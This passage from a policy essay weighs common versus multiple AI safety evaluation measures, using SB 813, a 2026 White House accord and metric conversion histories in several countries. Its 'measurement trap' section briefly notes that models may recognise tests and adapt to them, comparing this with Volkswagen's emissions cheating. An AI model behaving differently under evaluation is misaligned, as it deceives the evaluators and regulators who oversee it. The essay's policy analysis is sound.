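But the administration has weakened this threat. Its June order disclaims any power to require licences, and Vance has said he prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI show that the administration will act against particular models, but a company cannot easily tell whether keeping the accord would protect it.

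The reply also depends on somebody discovering a breach. Outsiders should be able to check in January whether each company has named an auditor. Unless the companies let their auditors publish, it will be much harder to learn whether an auditor saw enough of a company's work, or whether the company delayed a release because of the audit's findings.

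## The case for several measures, or for no common unit yet

Supporters of mandatory and voluntary adoption mostly agree that developers should end up using common tests. Some people would rather keep several measures in official use, as long as each is public and a qualified body applies it. Others think it is too early to make any measure official. A government that accepted the first view could start approving measures now, while one that accepted the second would approve none yet.

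### Why keep more than one measure

A single number can hide trade-offs. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI models, and a common rating gives each 70 out of 100. One scored 90 for accuracy and 50 for protecting private data, while the other scored 70 for both. The hospital would care about that difference, but could see it only if the tester published the two scores separately.

Keeping several measures also limits the damage from a bad one, because if three verifiers use different methods, one of them may notice a danger that the others miss. If the only lawful test misses a danger, nobody has to check any model for it.

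People in Britain and Canada use two sets of units, but they can convert one into the other. No fixed factor converts one AI verifier's scores into another's when the two use different tests. Several measures can therefore tell a customer more about one model, but they make it harder to compare models tested by different verifiers.

### California's independent verification organisations

California has adopted a version of this idea. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, creates a category of AI auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. An IVO could be a company, a nonprofit or a university. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO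 Dive.

Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the state's Government Operations Agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. Two IVOs could therefore test the same model in different ways, both with the state's approval.

| | What SB 813 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | By 1 January 2028, publish how to apply, the criteria for choosing IVOs, and the procedures for suspending or removing them. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies | Which existing standards to draw on |
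| IVO | Propose metrics, stay independent of the companies it assesses, and report each year on its methods and any changes in its funding | Whether to audit companies' compliance with state law |
| Developer | Nothing | Whether to hire an IVO or have an audit at all |

The law only partly meets the condition that the measures be public. An IVO's annual report must summarise its methods, but it goes to the agency and the Legislature, and the IVO can redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The report doesn't have to include audit results. It is due no sooner than 12 months after the state designates the IVO, so if the agency takes until the deadline to set its criteria, the first reports won't arrive before 2029.

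Earlier drafts went further than the final law. One would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. In another draft, a state commission would have written both a minimum standard and a more demanding safety standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped the commission too.

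These changes removed much of what the bill's sponsor, Fathom, had wanted. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety outcomes, competing verifiers check whether AI systems meet them, and developers opt in to gain public trust and legal clarity. SB 813 does not require the state to set any safety outcomes, and it gives developers that pass an audit much less legal protection. As in other voluntary schemes, a developer that expects to fail the audit has little reason to take part.

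Outside assessment can also be compulsory and still achieve little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, sets out eight conditions for outside assessment to be effective. The group worries that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to cover too little to change what employers do. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that experts do not agree on the main risks or how they might arise. Two qualified verifiers could therefore reach different verdicts because they were looking for different dangers.

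### Shopping for the easiest test

The main objection to having several measures is that developers will choose the easiest. How serious this is depends on whether a model has to pass all the tests or just one.

Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests, and the results are independent. If it has to pass all three, its chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the developer can try all three and advertise any pass, the model only has to pass one, and its chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. That is more than twice its chance under a single compulsory test. However, requiring all three would also fail more safe models, because one with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all three only 73% of the time.

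SB 813 is closer to the arrangement where one pass is enough. A developer chooses its own IVO, and the law does not require either of them to disclose a failure. A developer might not need to try several verifiers if it can find out in advance which one is lenient.

Verifiers may also have reason to be lenient. SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The IVO might still worry that it would lose the next contract if it gave a bad report. Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small, which puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies whose products they evaluate. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds similar gaps in the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The rules do not cover an evaluator with a pending job offer from the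 company under review, and they cannot stop evaluators from worrying whether the company will invite them back.

Supporters of several measures could answer much of this by requiring verifiers to register each audit before it starts and to publish its result. A customer would then see the two failures next to the one pass. The money problem needs a different solution. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), for example, proposes an independent body that would accredit and help fund evaluators.

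### Tests that nobody has agreed on

A more basic objection is that it is too early for any official measure, because AI tests have not earned the authority of a standard. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) starts from NIST's description of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised organisation. Most standards are voluntary, so they depend on people trusting how they were made. ISO, for example, has strict voting procedures, rules to balance the interests represented, and policies for handling opposing views.

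In other industries, experts usually agree on a standard first and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluations have come first and taken the standard's place. A company can write a test, run its own model on it, and present the score as if there were wide agreement on what it means. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, made headlines by passing the bar exam, but passing is different from doing a lawyer's job. Because nobody has agreed which tests suit which purposes, a company can choose the ones that make its model look good.

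Calling these tests standards also affects who counts as an expert. A good test for election misinformation requires knowledge of elections as well as software. Abdu and Jacobs worry that a company writing such a test starts to look like an authority on elections, and that decisions then move from regulators and specialists to AI engineers.

Abdu and Jacobs are a little generous to ordinary standards in their comparison, though they acknowledge that industry has often had too much influence there as well. Around the 1980s, small groups of companies began writing standards faster by leaving out the wider consultation. AI developers may do something similar. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN's reporting that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Such a body could get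 the developers to agree on tests, but it would not address Abdu and Jacobs's concern unless people outside the companies also had a real say.

Abdu and Jacobs do not think immature tests justify leaving AI unregulated. They criticise Senate testimony in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that testing was much less developed for AI than for cars and aeroplanes, and that the government should fund research on measurement. In their view, the testimony supported delaying regulation and kept industry expertise central to it.

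### The measurement trap

A better process might give AI tests the authority they lack, but the tests would still become less useful over time. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco describe this problem in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Once people know how they will be judged, they work towards the measure instead of what it was supposed to track. Schools teach to the test, and programmers whose bosses count lines of code write longer programs.

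A product can adapt to a test, which is less of a problem when measuring physical units. A sack of potatoes weighs the same whether or not anyone plans to weigh it, but Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test was over. AI developers could do the same. Gasser and colleagues argue that a model can also adapt without anyone programming it to, because developers use test results to improve models and some models can recognise a test.

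They would keep using tests, but each test would expire on a set date unless independent reviewers found that it still measured what it was meant to. Suppose scores on a safety test rise from 60 to 90 in a year, while the same models improve only from 60 to 65 on new tasks of the same kind. The reviewers would let the test lapse and try to find out why it had stopped working, because a replacement might soon fail for the same reason. Other warning signs include a sudden run of near-perfect scores and top models whose scores become hard to tell apart.

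Gasser and colleagues would also have regulators specify how to review a system instead of setting a number for it to reach. In their example, a platform's AI maximises the time users spend on it and learns to promote political arguments because these keep people scrolling. A panel of engineers, outside researchers and affected users would periodically ask who was being harmed and what would count as failure. Reviewers could change the measure when it proved inadequate.

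Finally, they want several measures at once, each covering something different. For an automated hiring system, these might assess how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects people from different groups at equal rates, and whether it still works on new kinds of applicants. This resembles the case for several measures, with two differences. Each system would be tested on all the measures, so its developer could not pick one, and every measure would need regular renewal.

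Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, also argue for continuing evaluation with a basis in law, instead of one-off tests. Developers would then find it harder to know in advance what they had to achieve. Gasser and colleagues cite US rules under which companies that use AI in medical devices say in advance how they will change the system and check the changes. These rules are only a partial precedent for their proposal, because the rules cover changes to the device, while the proposal also requires regulators to keep changing the test.

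### What developers use in the meantime

If governments wait for better tests, developers will go on using their own. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in September 2026 that AI safety claims still relied entirely on evaluations that companies produced themselves or bought from assessors they chose. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says internal teams typically assess risk, with outside assessments added "where appropriate".

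Holding companies to their own rules can make this worse. New York's RAISE Act prohibits developers from violating their own safety frameworks. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this rewards companies for promising little. For example, a developer that pledges to run ten difficult tests could break the law by skipping one, while one that pledges to run a single easy test can comply easily.

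Requiring only disclosure for now would help reduce selective reporting, especially if developers had to list every test they ran and not only the ones they passed, but it would not reveal dangers they never tested for.

Anthropic has changed its position on waiting. In 2024 it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but said it was not yet obvious what would work and that the way to find out was to try a testing system. By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His reason for the change was that the risks had arrived, not that the science of testing had matured. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes both positions.

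Anthropic's accompanying proposal shows how a government could require outside scrutiny without first choosing a unit. An evaluator would see the company's full risk report, get access to its most capable models, and publish a review in which it stated whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. These reviews would not give customers scores to compare, and a developer could still look for a lenient evaluator. But the evaluator would have to publish its reasons, so other experts could see where it had been too lenient.

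## Does voluntary adoption finish without a deadline?

Australia and the United States both described their change to metric units as voluntary. Australia began in 1970 and finished in 1988. The United States passed a conversion Act in 1975, but Americans still buy petrol by the gallon. Australia set target dates and the United States did not, which may explain the different outcomes. However, the two countries also differed in size, trade and politics, and they meant different things by "voluntary".

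### An American law without a date

When Congress legalised metric units in 1866, the House committee behind the bill expected Americans to discover how convenient the metric system was. A later Congress could then "fix the date for its exclusive adoption". The Act set no target and did nothing to promote the system, as GAO noted in its 1978 audit, and no later Congress fixed the date. In 1893 the Treasury defined the yard and pound in terms of the metre and kilogram, but this changed nothing for shoppers.

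Interest in metrication revived in the 1960s, particularly after Britain began to convert, according to the Congressional Research Service (1997). Congress ordered a study in 1968 that led to the National Bureau of Standards' *A Metric America* in 1971. The report recommended a firm government commitment, a central body to coordinate the change, timetables drawn up by each sector, and a mostly metric country within ten years. Australia had adopted much the same plan a year earlier. Critics of the American study, including some former members of the study group, said the bureau had favoured conversion from the start and not properly examined the costs.

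The Senate passed a ten-year bill in 1972, but the House did not act on it. Labour unions were among the opponents. *The Metric Hearings of 1975* (Metric Maven, 2013), from a pro-metric website, quotes testimony by the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, that any official policy of encouraging conversion was premature. Congress dropped the ten-year goal and passed an Act in December 1975. In his *Statement on Signing the Metric Conversion Act of 1975*, President Ford (1975) stressed that conversion would be "completely voluntary".

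US Congress' *Public Law 94-168* (1975) created a 17-member US Metric Board to plan and coordinate the change. The Board had "no compulsory powers" unless Congress later granted them. According to GAO testimony summarised in *Oversight of the United States Metric Board* (1979), Congress wanted the Board neither to advocate conversion nor to discourage it. Its job was to help industries that had already decided to convert, so nobody had the job of persuading the rest. The Senate did not confirm the members until 1978, more than two years after Ford signed the Act.

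Even people close to the law disagreed about what it meant. Olin Teague, who had chaired the House science committee, thought it set a clear policy of converting, while GAO thought it left the country neutral between the two systems. In GAO's 1978 surveys, 42% of small businesses and 23% of the public believed conversion was mandatory, and fewer than 20% knew the actual policy.

Under the 1975 Act, the Board was supposed to continue until Congress declared its mission complete. President Reagan closed it in 1982 to save money, when most of the country still used customary units.

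### The industries that changed anyway

Some American industries did convert, and GAO's 1978 audit described their progress. Drinks producers are especially useful to compare because they sold to the same public, often through the same shops.

| Industry | Position in 1978 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wine and spirits | Changing all bottles to metric sizes, wine by 1 January 1979 and spirits by 1 January 1980 | Marketing |
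| Soft drinks | Several large producers selling some metric sizes, with no plan for the whole industry | One producer's metric bottles had sold well |
| Beer | Customary sizes only | Brewers expected costs and no benefits |
| Milk | Customary sizes only | Dairies saw no benefit, and their sizes were already simple |
| Cars | Manufacturers ordering metric parts from their suppliers | Large multinational firms had decided to convert |

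Outside these industries, medicine was already almost entirely metric. Oil companies expected few benefits, and home appliance makers had done little to convert. This mostly fits the argument for voluntary adoption, which is that firms convert when it suits their business.

But the prospect of a national deadline seems to have influenced some of these decisions, even though the deadline never became law. GAO found that most of the giant multinationals that converted had decided to do so when Congress seemed likely to pass the ten-year law. Some would probably have converted eventually because they had factories in metric countries.

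Their suppliers also had limited freedom. A bolt maker could refuse to make metric bolts only if it was willing to lose General Motors as a customer. GAO warned that a voluntary decision by a large company or a government agency could in effect be compulsory for everyone who depended on it.

Other firms were waiting for one another. Manufacturers said they would produce metric goods once customers ordered them, and customers said they would order once the goods were available. Answers to GAO's survey suggest a similar problem. More businesses supported conversion than expected to gain from it themselves, and both large and small firms were more positive about its benefits to the country than to their own company. This fits the coordination argument for a mandate, although respondents may also have been repeating the common view that conversion was good for the country.

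The trade benefits may have been small. Among the 500 largest industrial companies, 60% of respondents thought a common system would make trade easier, but more than 80% expected no significant change in their own exports or imports. Fewer than 5% considered units a major obstacle to trade. Price, quality and reputation mattered much more. If these firms were right, many of them kept customary units because converting was not worth the money, and a deadline would have forced them to convert anyway.

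Wine and soft drinks offer a better test of what a deadline can do, because producers of both had begun to sell metric sizes for commercial reasons. The federal bureau that regulated alcohol wrote deadlines for wine and spirits into its rules, after which no bottler could use the old sizes, so the change reached every producer. Soft drink producers had no common deadline, and American shops still sell cola in both 2-litre bottles and 12-ounce cans.

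A completed conversion can still leave consumers worse off. GAO found that most wines and spirits in new metric sizes had risen in price per unit of volume, by up to 11% more than those that had not converted. The largest increases came where the size change made prices hardest to compare. GAO collected these figures in places with some price controls, so they may not represent the whole country.

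GAO also thought that metric use was growing. Many businesses were converting because they believed the change was inevitable, and GAO expected the country to become mostly metric eventually if the existing policy and trend continued. Nearly half a century later, the country is still not mostly metric. Once the government closed the Board and stopped talking about a national changeover, firms had less reason to expect their competitors to convert.

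### The deadline of 1992

Congress tried again in 1988. It made metric the preferred system for American trade and commerce and required federal agencies to use it in purchasing, grants and other business by the end of the 1992 fiscal year. Agencies could make exceptions where metric units were impractical or likely to cause significant inefficiency or loss of markets for American firms.

This law set a deadline, but agencies made little progress at first. GAO's *Metric Conversion* (1990) covered 37 agencies. Only six had completed their guidelines, and 27 had done less than a quarter of the required transition work. None had set specific dates for completing its own conversion. In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that put the Commerce Department in charge and gave every agency until 30 November to produce a plan.

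The order got agencies to write plans, and by the time of GAO's *Metric Conversion* (1994), more than 30 had produced some combination of guidelines, plans and progress reports. Buying metric products was much harder, because few American firms sold them and the government was too small a customer in most markets to change that. Federal rules also required agencies to buy ordinary commercial products where possible, and most of these were not metric. The Defense Department and NASA obtained exemptions for several new purchases.

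Outside purchasing, agencies met opposition from the people they dealt with. The agriculture secretary waived metric requirements for programmes that directly involved farmers. The Interior Department found that 72 of the 74 oil and gas companies and trade associations it surveyed opposed conversion to metric. The National Weather Service worked in metric units but converted its data to customary units for the public, because broadcasters feared complaints.

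Federal construction was the main exception. The government spent about $40 billion a year on it, and by July 1993 projects worth about $12 billion were going metric. Builders could switch fairly easily because about 95% of building products stayed the same size and only the numbers describing them changed. The remaining products caused trouble when some federal projects required materials in round metric dimensions, and in 1996 Congress amended the law to stop this from raising the cost of federal buildings. Congress's explanation is in the US Code, available from govinfo.

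The same happened in road building. The Transportation Department planned to require metric design in its $18 billion highway programme from late 1995, but Congress postponed the requirement, then made it optional in 1998. Most states that had begun designing roads in metric units later went back to feet and inches.

American science, medicine and car making are now largely metric, as are bottles of wine and spirits. Many food packages show both systems. Road signs, public weather forecasts, petrol pumps and most house building still use customary units. Under the 1988 deadline, agencies wrote plans and changed numbers on drawings, but they found ways around it when compliance required suppliers to make different products.

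### How Australia set its dates

Australia's metric conversion began with a Senate inquiry, which reported in May 1968. All parties supported its recommendation to convert. Parliament passed the Metric Conversion Act in 1970, and the government appointed a 13-member Metric Conversion Board to manage the conversion over about ten years.

The most detailed account is the Australian government's official history, by Kevin Wilks. Sven quotes it at length in *And now for something completely different*, a post on a pro-metric website. Wilks explains that the government did not hold a referendum because few people knew both systems well enough to judge, and because it considered conversion mainly a technical change. The Senate inquiry had instead taken evidence from anyone who wanted to give it.

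The Act committed the country to converting, and the sector committees decided by consensus when and how. According to Wilks, the Board never tried to force a decision on a committee, but it coordinated conversion dates across related industries so that, for example, food companies and their packaging suppliers could change together.

According to GAO's 1978 audit, "voluntary" in Australia and other converting countries meant that industries agreed on how and when to convert within a national programme. In the United States, it also meant that each firm could decide not to convert. The Australian and American boards therefore had different jobs. *For Good Measure* (2004), Jan Todd's history of Australian measurement, describes the Australian board's head, Alan Harper, as a "metric missionary" who wanted the country to use only metric units (quoted in The Metric Maven's *Australian Metrication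 & American Procrastination*). An American board member with the same view could not have made it official policy.

The sectors converted in stages. The wool industry finished by the end of 1971. Packaging for grains, dairy products and eggs changed in 1972. Primary schools began teaching the new units that same year, and secondary schools followed in 1973. The building industry finished by 1976.

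Road signs needed the closest planning because two speed limits on the same road could be dangerous. Before the changeover date, 1 July 1974, workers put up covered metric signs beside the imperial ones. Over the next month they uncovered the metric signs and took down the imperial ones, changing practically every sign in the country. Only bridge clearance and flood depth signs showed both units. Opponents had predicted "slaughter on the roads" because drivers would misunderstand metric speeds. Wilks says this did not happen, though the quoted passage gives no accident figures.

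Legal compulsion came separately and was limited. The Australian Parliament and the states passed no new general law to enforce the change after 1970. Where a sector needed compulsion, legislators replaced imperial units with metric ones in existing Acts and regulations. Once its sector's rules changed, a shop or factory could lose the right to use imperial units for a particular purpose, while other uses remained legal. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on the Container Method of Handling Cargoes*, a page of committee history that also covers the metric inquiry, emphasises that metric was not compulsory and that Australians can still order a pint of beer.

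The government dissolved the Board in 1981, before the work was finished. The National Standards Commission handled the remaining conversions from 1984 to 1988, when the last few imperial units went out of general use. The ten-year programme took about 18 years, although most people's daily lives had changed in the first seven or eight.

Public spending was modest. According to the encyclopedia article *Metrication in Australia*, the Board spent A$5.955 million over 11 years, and the federal government gave the states another A$10 million. The total was a little over A$1 for each of the country's roughly 14 million people.

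Private costs are much harder to establish. Opponents claimed that conversion cost A$2.5 billion, or A$179 per person. Wilks replied that even this was only about A$18 per person per year over a decade, and small compared with the benefits. Sven suggests that the figure may have included replacements that firms would have needed anyway. Petrol pumps, for example, would have needed replacing because the price was approaching A$1 a gallon, which the mechanical pumps of the time couldn't display. Neither figure is a careful estimate of the extra cost, and the low public spending is little guide to it because firms paid for their own conversion.

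New Zealand did much the same thing faster. Its government set up a Metric Advisory Board in 1969, sectors worked to a common programme, and an amendment to the weights and measures law completed the change in December 1976. This makes it less likely that Australia succeeded by luck, but New Zealand is only partly independent evidence because it was also small and English-speaking, traded heavily with Australia and Britain, and could learn from both.

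### Differences besides the deadline

Trade gave Australian firms more reason to convert than American firms had. By the late 1960s, more than three quarters of Australia's exports went to metric countries, and Britain, an important trading partner that was not yet metric, had started converting. American firms had a much larger home market. Exporters gain more from converting than firms that sell at home, so at the same cost, conversion would have been worthwhile for a larger share of Australian firms than of American ones, even without a deadline.

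Size also affects how easily a country can plan. GAO noted in 1978 that no country with an economy and population close to the size of America's had converted. A few dozen committees could represent most of Australian industry, but that would have been much harder in the United States, with 218 million people and many more firms. But a large country can spread the fixed cost of rewriting a textbook or technical standard over more people. Size probably made agreement harder in the United States, though it would not necessarily have made conversion cost more per person.

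The federal structure is a weaker explanation. Australia is also a federation, and its states controlled much of the law on weights and measures, but they joined the programme and received federal money for it. When the US Federal Highway Administration proposed metric road signs in 1977, by contrast, the states would have had to carry out a plan they had not agreed to. The agency withdrew the proposal after Congress and the public protested.

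Australia had also replaced pounds, shillings and pence with a decimal dollar in 1966, and New Zealand had done the same in 1967. Adults in both countries had therefore recently seen that they could cope with a planned national changeover. Americans had used decimal money since the 1790s, so they had no recent experience of this kind. However, Britain adopted decimal currency in 1971 and still uses miles and pints, so a successful currency change isn't enough to complete metrication.

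Political support may have mattered more. The Australian Board's final report, as extracted by UKMA, credits the commitment of federal and state governments and the backing of every party, and says the change was almost free of political dispute. The Board was judging its own work, and Australia had an Anti-Metric Association, but no major party sided with the opponents. In the United States, support for metrication was strongest among education officials, state governments and the largest companies, while most of the public opposed it.

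The Australian Board believed that people feared the unfamiliar and that most would support the change only after living through it, so it did not think public support had to come first. American policy in 1866 and again in 1975 instead relied on people choosing metric units once they knew them. Few people become familiar with units that nobody around them uses, so this approach could have failed even if Americans had no strong objection to metric.

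Britain began converting in 1965 with a target of finishing in about ten years, and it shared several of Australia's other advantages. UKMA's *Comparison with Australia* attributes the two countries' different results partly to leadership. Australia's prime minister announced a programme that covered all of society from the start, while a fairly junior British minister announced one led by industry. UKMA campaigns for metrication and has reason to blame weak government, but its comparison does suggest that a target achieves little unless someone breaks it into dates for particular sectors.

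The American record also cannot show what a deadline would have done in 1975. Congress dropped the ten-year goal partly because many people opposed it, and the same opposition slowed conversion. If Congress had narrowly passed the goal, it might have abandoned it later, as it did with metric road design in the 1990s.

The evidence most strongly supports planning. Australia set a national goal, its industries chose dates they thought they could meet, and the law changed when they were ready. The country completed its conversion with little compulsion. The United States relied on individual firms without a shared goal and did not finish, despite substantial progress in the industries that wanted to convert. The US wine and spirits industries used a method closer to Australia's and completed their conversion. Comparing them with other US industries avoids most of the differences between countries,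 although wine producers had already shown that they wanted the change.

### Comparing the American Acts with the AI accord

The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, like the 1975 Act, but it now has dates. In that respect it is closer to the 1988 Act, which set a deadline without a penalty.

| | 1975 Act | 1988 Act | AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was to act | Anyone who chose to | Federal agencies | Six named companies |
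| Goal | More metric use, with no preferred system | Metric units in federal business | Internal safety controls, outside audits and board reviews |
| Deadline | None | End of the 1992 fiscal year | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who follows progress | A Board without powers | Congress, and from 1991 the Commerce Department | A White House task force, auditors and company boards |
| Penalty for missing it | None | None | None |

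The accord has some advantages over both laws. The six companies control their own models and tests, so they do not have to wait for millions of customers or for suppliers to make new products. Outsiders can also see whether a company has missed a date, whereas the 1975 Act set no dates for firms.

The experience after 1988 suggests a different risk, that organizations will meet a deadline without changing what they do. Agencies responded to theirs mainly by writing guidelines and plans, which they could do without changing what they bought. A company could likewise meet every December commitment that Stan lists and still test its models exactly as it does now. The January standards matter more, but they need not match across the six companies.

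The goal is also less definite. Australian industries could disagree about when to adopt the kilogram, but its mass was already defined. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the September signing that the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was "still under discussion". A deadline can push companies to complete an agreed task, but on its own it does little to settle what the task should be.

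Both the 1975 Act and the accord left open the possibility of compulsion. Congress could have given the Metric Board powers but never did. The accord is equally vague, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Large American companies seem to have responded to the prospect of a ten-year metric law while a specific bill was moving through Congress, and conversion slowed considerably after that prospect disappeared. A bill with a deadline would therefore probably put more pressure on AI companies than a general statement that regulation might follow.

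The wine bottle example suggests one way to make the accord's dates more reliable. The six companies could agree on a common test and a date to start using it, and a regulator could then make that date binding on every frontier developer, including those that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon. But if the companies could not agree on a test, the regulator would have to choose one or let the date pass.

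## Is a decree enough?

Australian industries agreed on their conversion dates first, and the law followed. France, India, Japan and Brazil legislated before most of their people had used a metric scale or ruler. All four now use the metric system, but the change took less than ten years in India and about seventy in Brazil.

### France, 1795 to 1840

A French law of April 1795 named the new units, including the metre, the litre and the gram. The government introduced them one district at a time, starting with Paris, and badly underestimated the work. Paris had one metre stick for every twenty it needed. Officials also handed out thousands of pamphlets, but many people in France could not read.

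The metre's length was provisional until December 1799, when a second law corrected it by about a third of a millimetre. The correction was too small to matter in everyday trade, but people disliked the new names. In November 1800 the government ordered the whole country to use metric units from September 1801, and tried to soften the change by allowing old names for them. A kilogram could now be called a *livre*, or pound, although the old *livre* had weighed 489 grams. Débarbat and Dumont, in *The decimal metric system*, report frequent confusion and fraud. National Geographic's *The French Revolution not only toppled a king* (2020) says that sellers also rounded prices up when they converted them, which gave the new units a bad reputation.

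Many people complied only on paper. The law required metric units in building contracts and land sales, but artisans measured and bought materials in the old units and converted the figures afterwards. Even the Paris bureau of weights and measures once gave the weight of a shipment of metric standards in pounds, as Giunta (2023) recounts in *Metrication in France and Beyond*.

Giunta also gives the historian Ken Alder's explanation for the resistance. The French had mainly asked for the same measures everywhere, but scientists added decimal divisions, a new vocabulary and a standard taken from the size of the Earth. Decimals help with calculations, but a shopkeeper can divide twelve ounces into thirds or quarters more easily than ten. Some old land measures also reflected labour, which a uniform unit of area did not. One example was the area a person could clear in a day, which was smaller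 where the ground was hard.

The wheat harvest of 1811 was very bad, and many people blamed the new units for the high price of wheat. Local prefects told the government that bringing back the old units might calm things down. In 1812 Napoleon's government allowed shops to use a *toise* of exactly two metres, divided into six feet, and a *livre* of exactly 500 grams, which was the *livre*'s third official value in 23 years. Public works and larger commercial deals still had to use the legal metric units, and schools had to teach the decimal system.

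A law of July 1837 ended this compromise and made metric units the only lawful ones from 1 January 1840. This attempt succeeded even though people had not come to like the system. Débarbat and Dumont say that opposition grew after 1840, and in 1846 Victor Hugo was still calling the kilogram legal slang.

Other things had changed since 1795. Two generations of children had learned the metric system at school. In the 1830s the government told prefects and inspectors to check traders more strictly, and officials destroyed many old standards so that nobody could go back to them. Traders had two and a half years' notice. The compromise units probably helped, because a shopkeeper could convert 500-gram *livres* into kilograms by halving. But they also let shops avoid the decimal system for another 28 years.

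The gap between the first law and compulsory use was 45 years, and the *livre* outlasted even that.

### India's two attempts

India first passed a metric law in 1870, under British rule. It made the kilogram the unit of weight, under the Indian name *seer*, and the metre the unit of length. The government in London had agreed only to the kilogram and ordered a narrower Act, which followed in 1871. The viceroy, Lord Mayo, was then murdered, and his successor wanted less legislation. Most of the railways did not want new weights either, and the Act became a "dead letter", according to the official history, Verman and Kaul's *Metric Change in India* (1970). It remained law, unused, until 1939.

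Independent India tried again in December 1956. The *Standards of Weights and Measures Act, 1956* gave the government up to ten years and let it set different dates for different areas and kinds of business.

The Indian government had to build an inspection service almost from nothing. Only three or four states regulated weights systematically. In some of the others, the police were supposed to check weights alongside their normal duties, and elsewhere tinsmiths adjusted them. Planners allowed one inspector for every 2,000 commercial establishments, or 1,000 to 1,200 inspectors for the country. New inspectors took a three-month course in Patna, and government mints made the standard weights they would use. The central government gave the states half the net cost and lent them the other half over 20 years. Traders paid a small fee to have their weights stamped, and these fees eventually covered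 the whole cost of inspection in many states.

India's states were responsible for enforcement, so the central government wrote a model law for them, and all of them adopted it. It also met state weights and measures officials twice a year. K. V. Venkatachalam, the civil servant in charge, writes in Verman and Kaul's book that some state officials laughed at the plan on his first visit. On his second they thought it too complicated, and on his third some were angry, which he took as a sign that the measures were starting to have an effect.

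Metric weights became lawful on 1 October 1958 in government departments, large organised industries and selected cities, including Bombay, Calcutta and Madras. The old weights could remain in use alongside them for up to three years. In Parliament of India's *Standards of Weights and Measures (Amendment) Bill* (1960), a record of the debate, the deputy commerce minister explained that the whole country could not switch at once because nobody could make and distribute the roughly 50 million new weights it needed that quickly. The first areas would have to use metric weights from October 1960, and the rest would have two years to prepare.

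One member, Tyagi, objected that the shops in a market have to change together, because neighbours cannot sensibly use different weights. Giving each area its own cut-off date largely solved this coordination problem, though neighbours could still differ during the overlap.

Another member, Harish Chandra Mathur, worried about cheating. In Jodhpur, he said, a *seer* of clarified butter had weighed 100 *tolas* and cost 6 rupees. When the state adopted a *seer* of 80 *tolas*, the price stayed at 6 rupees, so butter became 25% more expensive by weight. Verman and Kaul confirm that traders often overcharged during the metric change too. The government printed tables that converted prices as well as weights, and state rules required shops to display them until the end of 1966. Inspectors were cautious about prosecuting anyone in the early years.

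The ban on older units is usually dated to April 1962. Verman and Kaul date nationwide uniformity to 1964, perhaps because metric measures of capacity had been introduced only in April 1961. The gap between law and use was therefore six to eight years.

Having no single national system to defend may have helped India. Officials found about 150 systems of weights, and the *maund* ranged from 280 to 8,320 *tolas* (about 3 to 97 kilograms). Any uniform system would have made most people change, so choosing the metric one added little disruption. But India had the same variety in 1870, when its first Act failed, and France had many local systems in 1795. At most, this variety made a good plan easier to carry out. Venkatachalam treats the variety mainly as a difficulty. India could change its currency on a single day because everyone already used the same rupee, but weights had to change in stages.

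He gives more credit to timing. India had little heavy industry in 1956, so it had fewer machines to replace. Even so, the government exempted factory production from the ten-year limit. Jute exporters kept packing cloth in bales of 1,000 and 2,000 yards for British and American customers. Verman and Kaul's contributors were mostly officials who had worked on the change and had reason to praise it, but the editors admit many tasks remained.

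### Japan's postponed deadlines

Japan had inspectors and laboratories long before it made metric units compulsory, but the changeover still took 38 years. A law of 1891 kept the traditional units but defined them in metric terms, so that the *shaku*, a unit of length, was 10/33 of a metre. Hashimoto's *The introduction of the metric system to Japan* describes how each prefecture set up a testing station, and how a Tokyo college trained about sixty specialists between 1891 and 1893 to staff them. Traders had to have their measures tested every five years.

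British engineers had taught much of Japanese industry to work in feet and pounds. The government accepted these units in 1909 but tried to discourage them by testing British-style instruments at only three stations and charging more for the tests. In 1911, more than half of the scales tested at those stations were still British-style.

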